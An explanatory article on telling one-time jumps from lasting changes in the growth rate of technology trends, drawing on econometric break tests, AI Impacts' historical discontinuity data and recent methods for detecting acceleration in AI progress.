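# Changes in the growth rate of technology trends compared with one-time jumps

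## What is the difference between a jump and a change in growth rate?

A technology trend is a record of how some measurable property of a technology changes over the years, such as the speed of ships, the price of artificial light, or the number of calculations a dollar buys. Many trends follow a regular path for decades, which makes them useful for forecasting. A trend can leave its path in two ways. It can *jump*, gaining many years of progress at once and then continuing at the old pace, or it can *bend*, growing faster or slower from some date onward. The two may look much the same on a chart for the first few years, but the lead from a jump stays fixed while the lead from an upward bend keeps growing. The difference matters for any long forecast, including forecasts of how quickly AI might go from human-level research ability to something far beyond it.

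Economists make the same distinction when they study national income. In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, Lucas (1988) separated "growth effects", which change an economy's long-run growth rate, from "level effects", which raise or lower its growth path without changing the slope. In the standard growth model he reviewed, for example, a society that saves more ends up richer than one that saves less, but does not grow faster in the long run. Lucas complained that even sophisticated discussions of growth often leave it unclear which effect the writer means.

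### Level, growth rate and doubling time

The *level* of a technology is how good, cheap or large it is at a given date, and the *growth rate* is how fast the level changes. When the level rises by the same percentage every year, growth is exponential and can also be described by its *doubling time*, the time the level takes to double. Lucas calculates the doubling time in years by dividing 69 (100 times the natural logarithm of 2) by the growth rate in percent. Between 1960 and 1980, income per head grew by 1.4% a year in India, a rate that doubles income every 50 years, and by 7% a year in South Korea, a rate that doubles it every ten. After 50 years at these rates, Indians would be twice as well off as their grandparents, and South Koreans 32 times as well off.

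On an ordinary chart, where each step up the axis adds the same amount, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply, so a steady trend seems to speed up. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the level by the same factor, so the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 500 to 1,000. *Log transform straightens out exponential growth* (2007), a University of Maryland teaching page, uses the example of bacteria that double at every time step. Their numbers form a curve on the ordinary scale and a straight line on the logarithmic one, and the multiplying factor sets the slope of the line. Anything that shrinks by a constant factor, such as a falling price, also forms a straight line on the logarithmic scale, but the line slopes down.

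The logarithm of the level at time *t* is *a* + *gt*, where *a* is the logarithm's starting value and *g* is the growth rate. The trend jumps when *a* changes and bends when *g* changes.

### Five shapes

Suppose the level of some technology starts at 1 and doubles every two years. Just after the measurement in year 4, one of three changes happens. A jump multiplies the level by four, a bend permanently doubles the growth rate, and a temporary bend doubles the growth rate for only four years. The numbers below are invented.

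| Shape | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Lead over the steady trend in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | none |
| Jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 4 years |
| Bend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 6 years |
| Jump plus bend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 10 years |
| Temporary bend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 4 years |

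On a logarithmic chart, the steady trend is one straight line. The jump appears as two parallel lines, the later one higher. The bend appears as a single line with a corner. One reading of the record of computing power used to train AI models is that it has such a corner around 2012. A jump plus a bend appears as a break followed by a steeper line. The temporary bend has two corners, one where the line steepens and one where it returns to its old slope, now above the original trend. By year 10 it has reached the same level as the jump.

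Epidemiologists use nearly the same list when they judge whether a health policy worked. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) includes a change of level, a change of slope, both together, and a "temporary slope change leading to a level change", along with delayed and short-lived variants. Its worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. The researchers who first studied the ban expected a change of level, because the acute risk to the heart from secondhand smoke fades soon after exposure stops. Assuming a change of level, hospital admissions for acute coronary events were estimated to be 11% lower after the ban, which is a downward jump in the terms used here.

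### Years of past progress

A fourfold jump in computer speed and a fourfold jump in building height are the same size on a logarithmic chart, but the jump in height would be far more surprising because building heights have grown much more slowly. To compare the two, one can measure each jump in *years of past progress*, which is how long the old growth rate would have taken to produce the same gain.

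AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on how AI may develop, applies this measure to the history of technology in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. In its example, a metric has risen by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. Because the method subtracts elapsed time, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in one step counts as no jump. AI Impacts calls ten years or more a substantial discontinuity and a hundred or more a large one.

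In that example, growth adds units. For exponential trends, the same calculation works on logarithms. If the log of the level grows at rate *g* per year, a jump of size *J* in the log is worth *J*/*g* years of growth. A sudden doubling is therefore worth ten years of growth in a trend that grows like South Korea's income and fifty in one that grows like India's.

Because *g* is in the denominator, a jump equals more years of past progress when the earlier trend was slow. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives per unit weight roughly quadrupled over about a thousand years, from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. Early nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times TNT. That is about eleven more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate of one doubling every five hundred years. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI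 Impacts, 2015) gives a figure of about 7,000 years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, represented 2,085 years of past progress in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic, because all earlier messages had gone by ship.

The measure also depends on judgment about what the old trend was. AI Impacts' researchers assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow another curve, and they favor the exponential when in doubt. When progress seems to have entered a faster phase, they generally wait for the third point before treating it as a new trend, so they count a single surprising record as a jump and revise their view of the growth rate after two in a row.

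### When a bend overtakes a jump

Start the clock at the moment the trend leaves its old path. After *T* years the old trend would have added *gT* to the log of the level. If the growth rate has risen to *k* times its old value, the technology has added *kgT* instead, and it leads the old trend by (*k* − 1)*gT*. Dividing by *g* turns that lead into years of past progress:

lead from a bend after *T* years = (*k* − 1)*T*

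If the growth rate doubles, each calendar year brings as much progress as two years did at the old rate, so the technology gets one year further ahead of the old trend each year. The *slope ratio*, *k*, is the growth rate after the break divided by the growth rate before it.

A jump worth *N* years puts a technology *N* years ahead of its old trend, and that lead stays constant. If growth instead speeds up to *k* times the old rate, the lead after *T* years is (*k* − 1)*T*, which reaches *N* after *N*/(*k* − 1) years.

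A ten-year jump delivers ten years of progress at once, after which growth continues at the old rate. A doubled growth rate starting at the same time catches up with the jump after 10/(2 − 1) = 10 years, and a 3.5-fold growth rate catches up after 10/(3.5 − 1) = 4 years. If the old trend doubled every two years, the jump multiplies the level by 32, and ten years of normal growth multiply it by another 32, for a total of 1,024. The doubled growth rate, which doubles the level every year, also reaches 1,024 after ten years. The 3.5-fold rate meets the jump after four years, when both are at 128 times the starting level. After twenty years, the jump is still ten years ahead of the old trend, while the doubled rate is twenty years ahead and the 3.5-fold rate is fifty years ahead. Their levels are then 32, about a thousand and about 34 million times the level on the old trend, respectively.

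The crossing date does not depend on the old growth rate *g*, so it is the same for slow and fast technologies. However, a small increase in the growth rate takes a long time to match a jump. If the growth rate rises by a tenth, it takes a century to match a ten-year jump, and few forecasts reach that far. If the benefit of a technology depends on being ahead in every year along the way, the lead that the jump built up before the lines cross also counts. When the leads are added up year by year, the faster growth rate does not catch up until 2*N*/(*k* − 1) years have passed, which is twenty years and eight years in the two cases above.

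AI Impacts finds that book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. The slope ratio is about 2.4, so each year at the new rate gained 1.4 years on the old trend, and after about seventy years the bend had added more progress than a hundred-year jump would have. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, show both a jump and a bend. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts by the equivalent of 140 years of progress. Around the same time, the record began to climb by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. (This trend is a straight line on an ordinary scale, so the arithmetic uses the level instead of its logarithm.) At a slope ratio of nearly 14, the bend would add more than the jump did after about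 eleven years.

### Temporary bends

All of this assumes the faster growth lasts. If growth returns to the old rate after *D* years, the lead stays at (*k* − 1)*D* years from then on. A bend that lasts less than *N*/(*k* − 1) years never matches an *N*-year jump.

Many different temporary bends can leave a technology with the same lead over its old trend. It ends up ten years ahead after ten years at double the old rate, four years at 3.5 times, one year at eleven times, or one month at 121 times. On a chart with one point per year, nobody could tell the one-month bend from a jump. A jump is a temporary bend that is too short to see at the scale of the chart. Grace similarly notes that an object rising to a record altitude passes through every height in between, so strictly speaking all gains in altitude are continuous, and a jump exists only relative to the period one looks at.

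Lucas imagined an economy that removes an inefficiency that reduces its output by 5%, which he considered an enormous effect. If the gain were spread over ten years, growth would be half a percentage point higher each year for that decade. This would look like a change in growth rate in ten years of data, but like a small jump in a century of data, worth less than two years of normal American growth.

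Egypt's pyramids are an extreme case. On the figures Grace uses, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13. Five successive record pyramids then reached 146.5 metres within about a hundred years, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. This looks like a jump over millennia, but decade by decade it is a century of very fast growth. Grace judges the change in growth rate to be the more basic event, and the first great pyramid only the start of it. At the old exponential rate, the climb from 13 to 146.5 metres would have taken almost 18,000 years, so the pyramids were far ahead of the old trend. That lead then shrank by a year for every year the record stood still.

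### Trends that speed up all the time

Some trends have no single point where the growth rate changes, because the rate rises continuously. The best-known form is *hyperbolic growth*, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They reasoned that competition slows the growth of a crowded animal population, but that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. In the fitted curve, population is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time remaining until a date in late 2026. The population therefore doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so the doubling time is always about half of the time left. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov.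 13, 2026*, gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The past had looked like that. Hart (2026) notes in *News just in* that the doubling that brought humanity to one billion in 1805 took more than 300 years, and the next one took 121. The two after that took 48 years each, which is plain exponential growth, and the growth rate is now falling. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the formula lost its accuracy around 1993 because people had begun to have fewer children.

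On a logarithmic chart, a hyperbolic trend curves upward throughout. If two straight lines are fitted to it, the date of the breakpoint will depend on which years are included. Whether a data point counts as a jump also depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace, who uses British warships to represent the earlier trend, puts it some 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing linearly or exponentially. A hyperbola fits the warship data better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. However, the same hyperbola reaches infinite ship size by the late 1860s, while by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

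## How can a change in growth rate be told apart from a jump or from noise?

Measurements scatter around their trend, so a run of high points can come from a jump, a change in growth rate, or chance. Economists have worked on this problem for decades to find out whether events such as the crash of 1929 permanently changed the path of national output. They usually fit a trend line that can change at some date, then estimate how often scatter alone would produce a change that large.

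### The regression

Suppose a trend may have changed at date *B*. Let *D* be 0 up to that date and 1 after it (statisticians call such a switch a *dummy variable*). The regression is

log of level at time *t* = *a* + *gt* + *JD* + *b*(*t* − *B*)*D* + error

Before the break, *D* is zero, so the last two terms vanish and leave the old line, with starting value *a* and growth rate *g*. The coefficient *J* is the size of the jump, measured as the gap between the old and new lines at the break. The coefficient *b* is the change in the growth rate, so the slope ratio is (*g* + *b*)/*g*.

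The slope term has to count time from the break. If it were *tD* instead, the coefficient on *D* would measure the gap between the two lines at year zero rather than at the break. For example, if growth sped up by half a doubling a year in 2012 with no jump, that coefficient would be minus 1,006 doublings.

In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) used three versions of this broken line. The "crash" model has a *J* but no *b*, the "changing growth" model has a *b* but no *J*, and the third model has both. Perron treated the crash of 1929 as a downward jump in level and, in American output since the Second World War, the oil price shock of 1973 as a downward bend, or change in slope.

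### Known and unknown break dates

The classic test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, assumes that the researcher knows the break date. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the steps. Fit a single line to all the data and add up the squared errors; call the total *S*₀. Fit the broken line and do the same to get *S*₁. The broken line always fits at least as well, because it has more coefficients to adjust, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than useless coefficients would bring:

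*F* = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*k*] / [*S*₁/(*n* − *m*)]

Here *n* is the number of data points, *k* is the number of added coefficients (two, for *J* and *b*) and *m* is the total number of coefficients (four). If 20 points give *S*₀ = 10 and *S*₁ = 6, then *F* is 5.3. Without a break, *F* would exceed 3.6 5% of the time and 6.2 1% of the time, so the evidence for a break is moderate.

This reasoning fails if the researcher picked the date by looking at the chart. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to Perron's assumption about the two dates. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, explain that a break at the 1973 oil shock seems plausible because we already know that slower growth followed, so the date was in effect chosen from the data.

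An analyst who searches the data for the date of a change can report the search and correct for it. The Quandt-Andrews test calculates the test statistic at every candidate date and keeps the largest. Because the largest of many chance results is bigger than a typical one, the test needs a higher threshold. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual increase in false alarms is smaller, but it is still large. For one coefficient at the 1% level, Hansen gives a threshold of 12.16, compared with 6.63 for a test at a known date. The estimated change must therefore be about 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.6.

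Those thresholds apply to data without a trend. For trending data, a researcher can use special tables or switch from levels to yearly growth rates. In growth rates, a bend shows up as a lasting change in the average, and a jump shows up as a single spike.

Even the higher threshold can be too low in small samples. Hansen tested a forecasting model of American GDP for a break, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and got a statistic with a standard *p*-value of 0.008, meaning that chance alone should produce a value that large less than 1% of the time. A simulation fitted to the actual data raised the *p*-value to 0.106, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a break. The date was just as uncertain. The best estimate was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave an interval from mid-1981 to mid-2011, which excludes the best estimate.

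A trend may also break more than once. The Bai-Perron method, reviewed in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018), looks for the set of break dates that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, but *n* points contain at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 possible segments, so the computer can score each segment once and then find the best way to chain them together. To decide how many breaks to keep, Casini and Perron recommend first testing whether there are any breaks, and then testing whether one more break improves the fit enough to justify including it.

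The order matters for temporary bends, which have two breaks, with similar growth before the first and after the second. Casini and Perron note that a test for a single break has trouble with this pattern. According to a software manual from Estima, the Bai-Perron procedure can fit a change in level alone or in both level and slope, but not a pure bend, where the slope changes and the two pieces still meet. Using it on a pure bend will usually produce a small spurious jump.

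### Shocks that accumulate

The errors so far have been temporary. An unusually high reading lifts one point above the trend line, but the next point falls back to it. In many series, though, the effect of a shock lasts. If a new factory or a lost supplier shifts the level of a technology, next year's growth starts from the new level. Each year's change is the average growth rate plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. Economists say such a series has a *unit root*.

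A series of this kind often drifts away from any straight line for years at a time, and these stretches look like changes in growth rate. Suppose a technology grows by half a doubling a year on average, and each year also brings a lasting shock with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The difference between the growth rates in two successive five-year periods then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/5), or about 0.32 doublings a year. In roughly one comparison in nine, growth will appear to change by at least half a doubling a year, as much as the true rate itself, even though the process has not changed.

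A break in a trend can also be mistaken for accumulating shocks. Perron showed that when a series fluctuates around a trend with one break, the standard tests cannot rule out accumulating shocks, however much data there is. Once he allowed for the breaks of 1929 and 1973, most of the series he studied looked like temporary fluctuations around a broken line.

That finding relied on the choice of dates. Banerjee and colleagues estimated the date from the data and examined postwar output in seven rich countries. They could reject accumulating shocks in favour of a steady trend with a shift only for Japan. In three of the seven countries, output seemed to follow accumulating shocks around an average growth rate that fell in the early 1970s. So a series can have both a real change in growth rate and accumulating shocks, and the shocks make the change harder to establish.

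Some newer tests work whether errors are temporary or accumulate over time. Casini and Perron describe one that combines a test on levels, which suits temporary errors, with a test on year-to-year changes, which suits accumulating ones, and weights the two according to how the data behave. Such a test protects against mistaking accumulated errors for a change in growth rate, but it can't make up for the limited information in a short series.

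### How many points does it take?

How precisely a growth rate can be known depends on the scatter and on how far the measurements spread out in time. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors. The variance of a fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the measurement dates from their average. For *n* points spaced *d* years apart, that sum is *d*²*n*(*n*² − 1)/12, so

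standard error of the slope = σ / (*d* × √(*n*(*n*² − 1)/12))

If the spacing between data points stays the same, doubling their number makes the slope estimate almost three times as precise, because the new points also lengthen the period covered. The estimate of the new growth rate is therefore very uncertain for the first few points after a break, but the uncertainty shrinks quickly as more points are added.

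The table uses an invented technology that doubled every two years before the break and every year after it, so its growth rate rose from 0.5 to 1.0 doublings a year. It is measured once a year, with temporary errors of half a doubling (a factor of about 1.4 either way), and 15 of the measurements come from before the break. The table assumes that the date of the break is known and that the new trend line can start at any level, so that a jump is not mistaken for a change in growth rate.

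| Points after the break | Standard error of the new growth rate (doublings a year) | Chance of detecting the doubled rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 87% |
| 6 | 0.12 | 98% |

Five annual measurements are enough for most purposes. The number would rise to eight if there were twice as much noise, or if the growth rate rose by half instead of doubling. With quarterly measurements and the same independent errors, a researcher would need 12 points, which take three years to collect instead of five. If the shocks accumulate, with the same standard deviation of half a doubling a year, an 80% chance of detection would require about 18 years of data after the break. Measuring more often would not help in that case, because it would not change the shocks that accumulate over a year.

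Assuming that no jump happened and forcing the two trend lines to meet reduces the number of points needed from five to about three. However, any jump will then look like a change in growth rate. Suppose a technology jumped by one doubling, equal to two years of past progress, and then kept growing at its old rate. With three points after the jump, the joined fit would wrongly show growth speeding up by about three quarters.

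A large jump is much easier to detect than a change in growth rate. In the same example, the old line predicts the next point with a standard error of 0.57 doublings. A jump worth ten years of past progress is five doublings, or almost nine standard errors, so one point is enough to detect it if the measurement is sound. A jump worth two years is less than two standard errors and takes more points to detect. Doubling the growth rate raises the first point by only half a doubling, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

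A single point above the old trend line shows that something happened, but not whether it was a jump or a change in growth rate. A second point helps tell them apart, because it should be about as far above the old line as the first after a jump, and about twice as far after a change in growth rate. Whether a jump is visible depends on its size relative to the noise, and even a jump worth many years of progress can be relatively small. If a trend doubles every fifty years, a jump worth ten years of progress is only a fifth of a doubling, and noise of that size would hide it.

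Simulations based on real data show similar delays. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) simulated output per worker with the volatility of the Canadian data and an initial growth rate of 1.4% a year. The test used the true date of the break. When growth doubled, the test took about six quarters to have a 50% chance of detecting the change and five years to have a 90% chance. Reaching a 50% chance took about five years when growth rose by half, and less than a year when it tripled.

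Without such a hint, a change takes longer to detect, and the most recent years are the hardest to judge. The usual advice is to exclude the first and last 15% of the data from the search for a break. When van Norden extended the search to within 5% of either end, a test that should give false alarms 1% of the time gave them 2.3% of the time. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, had searched that close to the end when studying productivity in American durable-goods manufacturing. Van Norden's correction raised the *p*-value of the break Hansen found from 0.0016 to 0.0097, which is still significant at the 1% level.

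Statistical agencies also revise their figures. Revisions to the Canadian data sometimes erased a break that had looked convincing, and more often revealed one that nobody could have seen at the time. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, but van Norden recounts that economists' estimates of the long-run rate barely moved until 1999 and then rose sharply in 2000.

### Choosing between a jump, a bend and a steady line

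A significant test says that a single line fits badly. It does not say which replacement is best. One common way to choose is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which scores each model by its errors plus a charge for complexity:

BIC = *n* ln(*S*/*n*) + *p* ln *n*

*S* is the sum of squared errors, *p* is the number of quantities fitted, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. A bend adds two quantities to a steady line, the change in slope and its date. With 20 points, it must reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 26% to score better than the steady line. A jump plus a bend adds three quantities and must reduce it by at least 36%. A jump alone adds as many quantities as a bend alone, so whichever fits better has the lower score.

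Like the simpler tests, this form of the BIC assumes independent errors, so it can favor a model that fits the random drift produced by accumulated shocks. Casini and Perron also report simulations in which testing for one additional break at a time estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did, though the procedure sometimes stopped too early.

A stricter test is to hide the latest data, fit each model to the rest and see which one better predicts the hidden points. A break that only fits noise tends to predict badly, because the error from its new slope grows each year. If jump and bend models fit the past equally well, the gap between their forecasts will also grow by *b* each year. The test takes time because it needs some points after the break to fit the models and later ones to check the predictions. For forecasting, Hansen sees no good theory and suggests a simple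 rule: if there is evidence of a break, estimate its date and use only the data after it.

All these methods also depend on which data points are included. Researchers often keep only record-setters, because the best available ship or AI model usually matters more than the average one. But records can never fall, and a lucky one can stand for years, which looks like a jump followed by stagnation. Records also rise when more people try. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical attempt, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A field that grows from ten entrants a year to a hundred will therefore raise its record by about one standard deviation even if the typical entrant does not improve. This looks like a jump if the entrants arrive all at once, and like a temporary bend if they arrive over several years.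 Fitting all the points avoids this problem but lets cheap or deliberately small products pull the line down. A change that appears in both fits is more likely to be real.

### Detectors built for AI progress

Two works from 2025 tried to develop ways to detect an acceleration in AI progress and tested them on simulated data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one capability score for each model. Leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on this scale. The researchers simulated a doubling of that pace to find out how soon their method would detect it.

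In the example settings, 600 models appear at random dates over ten years, and 30 benchmarks become steadily harder. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Its true ability deviates from the trend by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, equal to about a month of progress. The program then estimates the models' abilities from their benchmark results, fits a line with one breakpoint to the leading models, and flags an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes exceeds a threshold. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the program detected the doubling within two to three months.

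That is far quicker than the five years in the example above because there is plentiful data and little noise. Six hundred models in ten years is 15 every three months. If all 15 counted and their abilities were known exactly apart from the noise, the standard-error formula gives a standard error of about 0.18 points a year for the new growth rate, a third of the change to be detected. When Ho and colleagues raised the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline, detection took about four times as long.

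In simulations with steady growth, the method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration had a 10% chance beforehand and the method never missed one, a reported acceleration would raise that chance to only about 23%. The false positives probably arise partly because the program first searches for the best date, then judges the slope ratio by its size and ignores its uncertainty. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. The same caution applies to its finding that the pace of progress in real models nearly doubled in 2024.

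The simulated conditions also favored the method. The simulated errors did not accumulate, and only one of four checks found the real errors consistent with a normal distribution. The simulations included steady growth and bends but no jumps, so they do not show how often the program would mistake a jump for a bend.

Orban (2025) proposes in *Jolting Technologies* to look for a "jolt", a period when the third derivative of capability is positive. The first derivative is the speed of improvement, the second is its acceleration, and the third is the rate at which the acceleration grows. Orban's program smooths the data, estimates the derivatives and looks for sustained peaks. On simulated series, it found 95% of jolts with 5% false alarms when noise was low, and 85% with 15% false alarms when noise was high. Orban did not test it on real records of AI capability because suitable long-run data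 were not available.

A more basic problem with the definition is that ordinary exponential growth meets it. The third derivative of *e*^(*kt*) is *k*³*e*^(*kt*), which is always positive when *k* is positive. A technology that has doubled every two years for a century therefore meets the criterion throughout, although its growth rate has never changed. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shrinking doubling times, but still treats it as the mark of growth faster than exponential. Taking the logarithm first and checking whether its slope increases would be simpler. It would also be less sensitive to noise, because it needs only second differences. For evenly spaced data, these multiply independent errors by about 2.4, while third differences multiply them by about 4.5. Smoothing reduces the noise, but it also turns a sudden jump into a gradual climb, and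 the third derivative is positive as the climb begins.

### The assumed curve

Every test in this section compares the data with an assumed normal trend, usually a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the real trend is a smooth curve, a test that fits straight lines to it will find breaks where the lines meet, even though the trend has none there. More data will make these false breaks look more significant.

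The number of jumps in the size of the Royal Navy's largest battleships depends on the assumed trend. AI Impacts examined the ships from 1637 to 1876 and, assuming linear or exponential growth, found eleven jumps of between ten and a hundred years in tonnage and six in displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. Against the hyperbola that shrank the lead of the *Great Eastern*, neither measure has a jump of more than ten years. Eleven upward surprises in 240 years suggest that the assumed trends rose too slowly and that growth was speeding up throughout, in which case singling out any one ship as a breakthrough is misleading. But the hyperbola soon reached infinity, so it was not a good guide to the future despite fitting the past closely.

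The choice of trend can also create jumps that a simpler trend doesn't show. When AI Impacts fitted one straight line to all the land speed records, no record was more than ten years ahead of the trend. When it split the same records into several straight trends, it found four jumps, each between 12 and 25 years ahead.

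## How often have technology trends changed their growth rate?

The search for jumps that AI Impacts ran from 2015 to 2020 is also the main source on how often growth rates change. It covered 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the intensity of lasers. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one relatively sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace made this count "at a glance", warned that the numbers might be a bit off, and advised checking the pattern before relying on it.

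### Choosing the trends

AI Impacts was looking for abrupt progress, so it did not pick technologies at random. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. It then looked for related measures with usable data, and left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished. The researchers expected the set to be "heavily skewed" towards large jumps and treated its frequencies as a loose upper bound. If jumps and changes in growth rate tend to occur together, 15 in 38 is also too high for technology in general.

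The count of slowdowns may be too low. Nobody asked for technologies that had suddenly stopped improving, so slowdowns entered the data only by accident. Some series were also too short to show much, such as the one on image recognition, which covers only 2010 to 2012.

The 38 trends also overlap. Four track the heights of structures, three track speeds across the Atlantic, and the Egyptian pyramids produce jumps in three trends. The number of jumps also varies with the type of measure. The 16 trends that track a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per unit weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness as explosives.

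### Five trends before and after

The table shows the rates AI Impacts measured for four trends and Grace's figures for light intensity. For books and light, which grew exponentially, the slope ratio compares logarithmic growth rates.

| Measure | Time of change | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1986–87 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
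| Airspeed record | 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
| Land speed record | 1960s | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |
| Book production, Western Europe | around 1500 | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |
| Greatest intensity of artificial light | 1940s | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year | about 130 |

Published growth rates for light intensity differ. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* gives 190% a year between 1943 and 2008, which would multiply intensity by about 10³⁰. But the same page puts the best lasers at about 10¹⁶ times the intensity of an argon flash, the brightest source in 1943, which uses explosives to heat argon gas. Grace's figure of 90% a year gives a factor of about 10¹⁸, which is much closer.

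These rates are averages between the first and last records in a period, so a jump within the period raises them. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the faster period starts from the record before the Fairey Delta 2's. The Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, was 19 years ahead of the old trend and accounts for about a quarter of the gain up to 1965. Without that jump, the record still rose by roughly 100 mph a year, six times the old rate.

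The superconductor figures have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* starts the second period in 1986, when the record was 35 kelvin, so that period includes the 1987 jump to 93 kelvin. But the record had passed 130 kelvin by 1993, a rise of about 6 kelvin a year after the jump, so growth was faster for at least those six years.

The evidence is weakest for books. The data points in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* are 50 or 100 years apart, and the estimates for handwritten books depend on many uncertain corrections. The growth of cities and the numbers of universities and monasteries explain almost 60% of the variation in medieval production per person. The old trend therefore reflected demand for books as well as the technology for copying them.

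### Bursts that ended

Book production kept growing at its faster rate until 1800, when the data end, but several of the other bursts were short. AI Impacts measured the faster rise in airspeed only until 1965, and its series ends in 1976. At the old rate of 16 mph a year, aircraft would have reached the 1965 record in the early 2030s, so the old trend has almost caught up with that record. Ammous (2017) points out in *Slowdown* that aircraft in service by then could no longer reach the speed and altitude records set four decades earlier. Commercial flights also took longer than they once had.

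The faster growth in land speed must have been brief as well, since no record was more than ten years ahead of a single straight line. Light intensity doubled every four months in the first fifteen years of lasers, or 45 times. AI Impacts gives an average of one doubling a year over roughly five decades, or about 50 in all. On these rounded figures, nearly all the doublings came in the first fifteen years.

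The longest stagnation followed the pyramids. The Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* counts it as a jump of about 9,000 years. Forty years later the Meidum Pyramid reached almost 92 metres, another 1,000 years ahead of the trend. Rapid growth continued for a few more decades, then gave way to four thousand years of slow growth. Before the pyramids, the record height had doubled roughly every 5,000 years. Between the tallest pyramid and the Eiffel Tower of 1889, it rose by no more than 20%. At that pace, doubling would take over 16,000 years, so growth was less than a third as fast as before the pyramids.

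Economists expect some inventions to raise the growth rate only temporarily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example. It raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, but once the market was saturated, the boost to growth ended and productivity stayed at its higher level.

### Does a jump predict faster growth?

Grace suggests that, if the association is real, a jump greatly raises the chance of further fast progress. Counting by trend supports this more strongly than counting by jump. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of ten years or more, and at least 14 of those 20 also had a sharp change in growth rate, compared with at most one of the other 18. But the 20 trends had 88 jumps in total. If each of the 14 had a single change in growth rate that coincided with a single jump, only 16% of jumps came with a change.

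The method produces part of the association between jumps and changes in growth rate. If growth speeds up just after one data point and the next comes *T* years later, that next point is (*k* − 1)*T* years ahead of the old trend, where *k* is the ratio of the new slope to the old. Around 1500 the book data are a century apart and *k* is 2.4, so a change in growth rate alone could appear as a jump of about 140 years. AI Impacts measured a jump of 180 years. For airspeed, where *k* is 8, a gap of a year and a half between records is enough for a change in growth rate to register as a jump of ten years. The researchers also usually measured the second fast point against the old trend, so one change in growth rate could count as two jumps.

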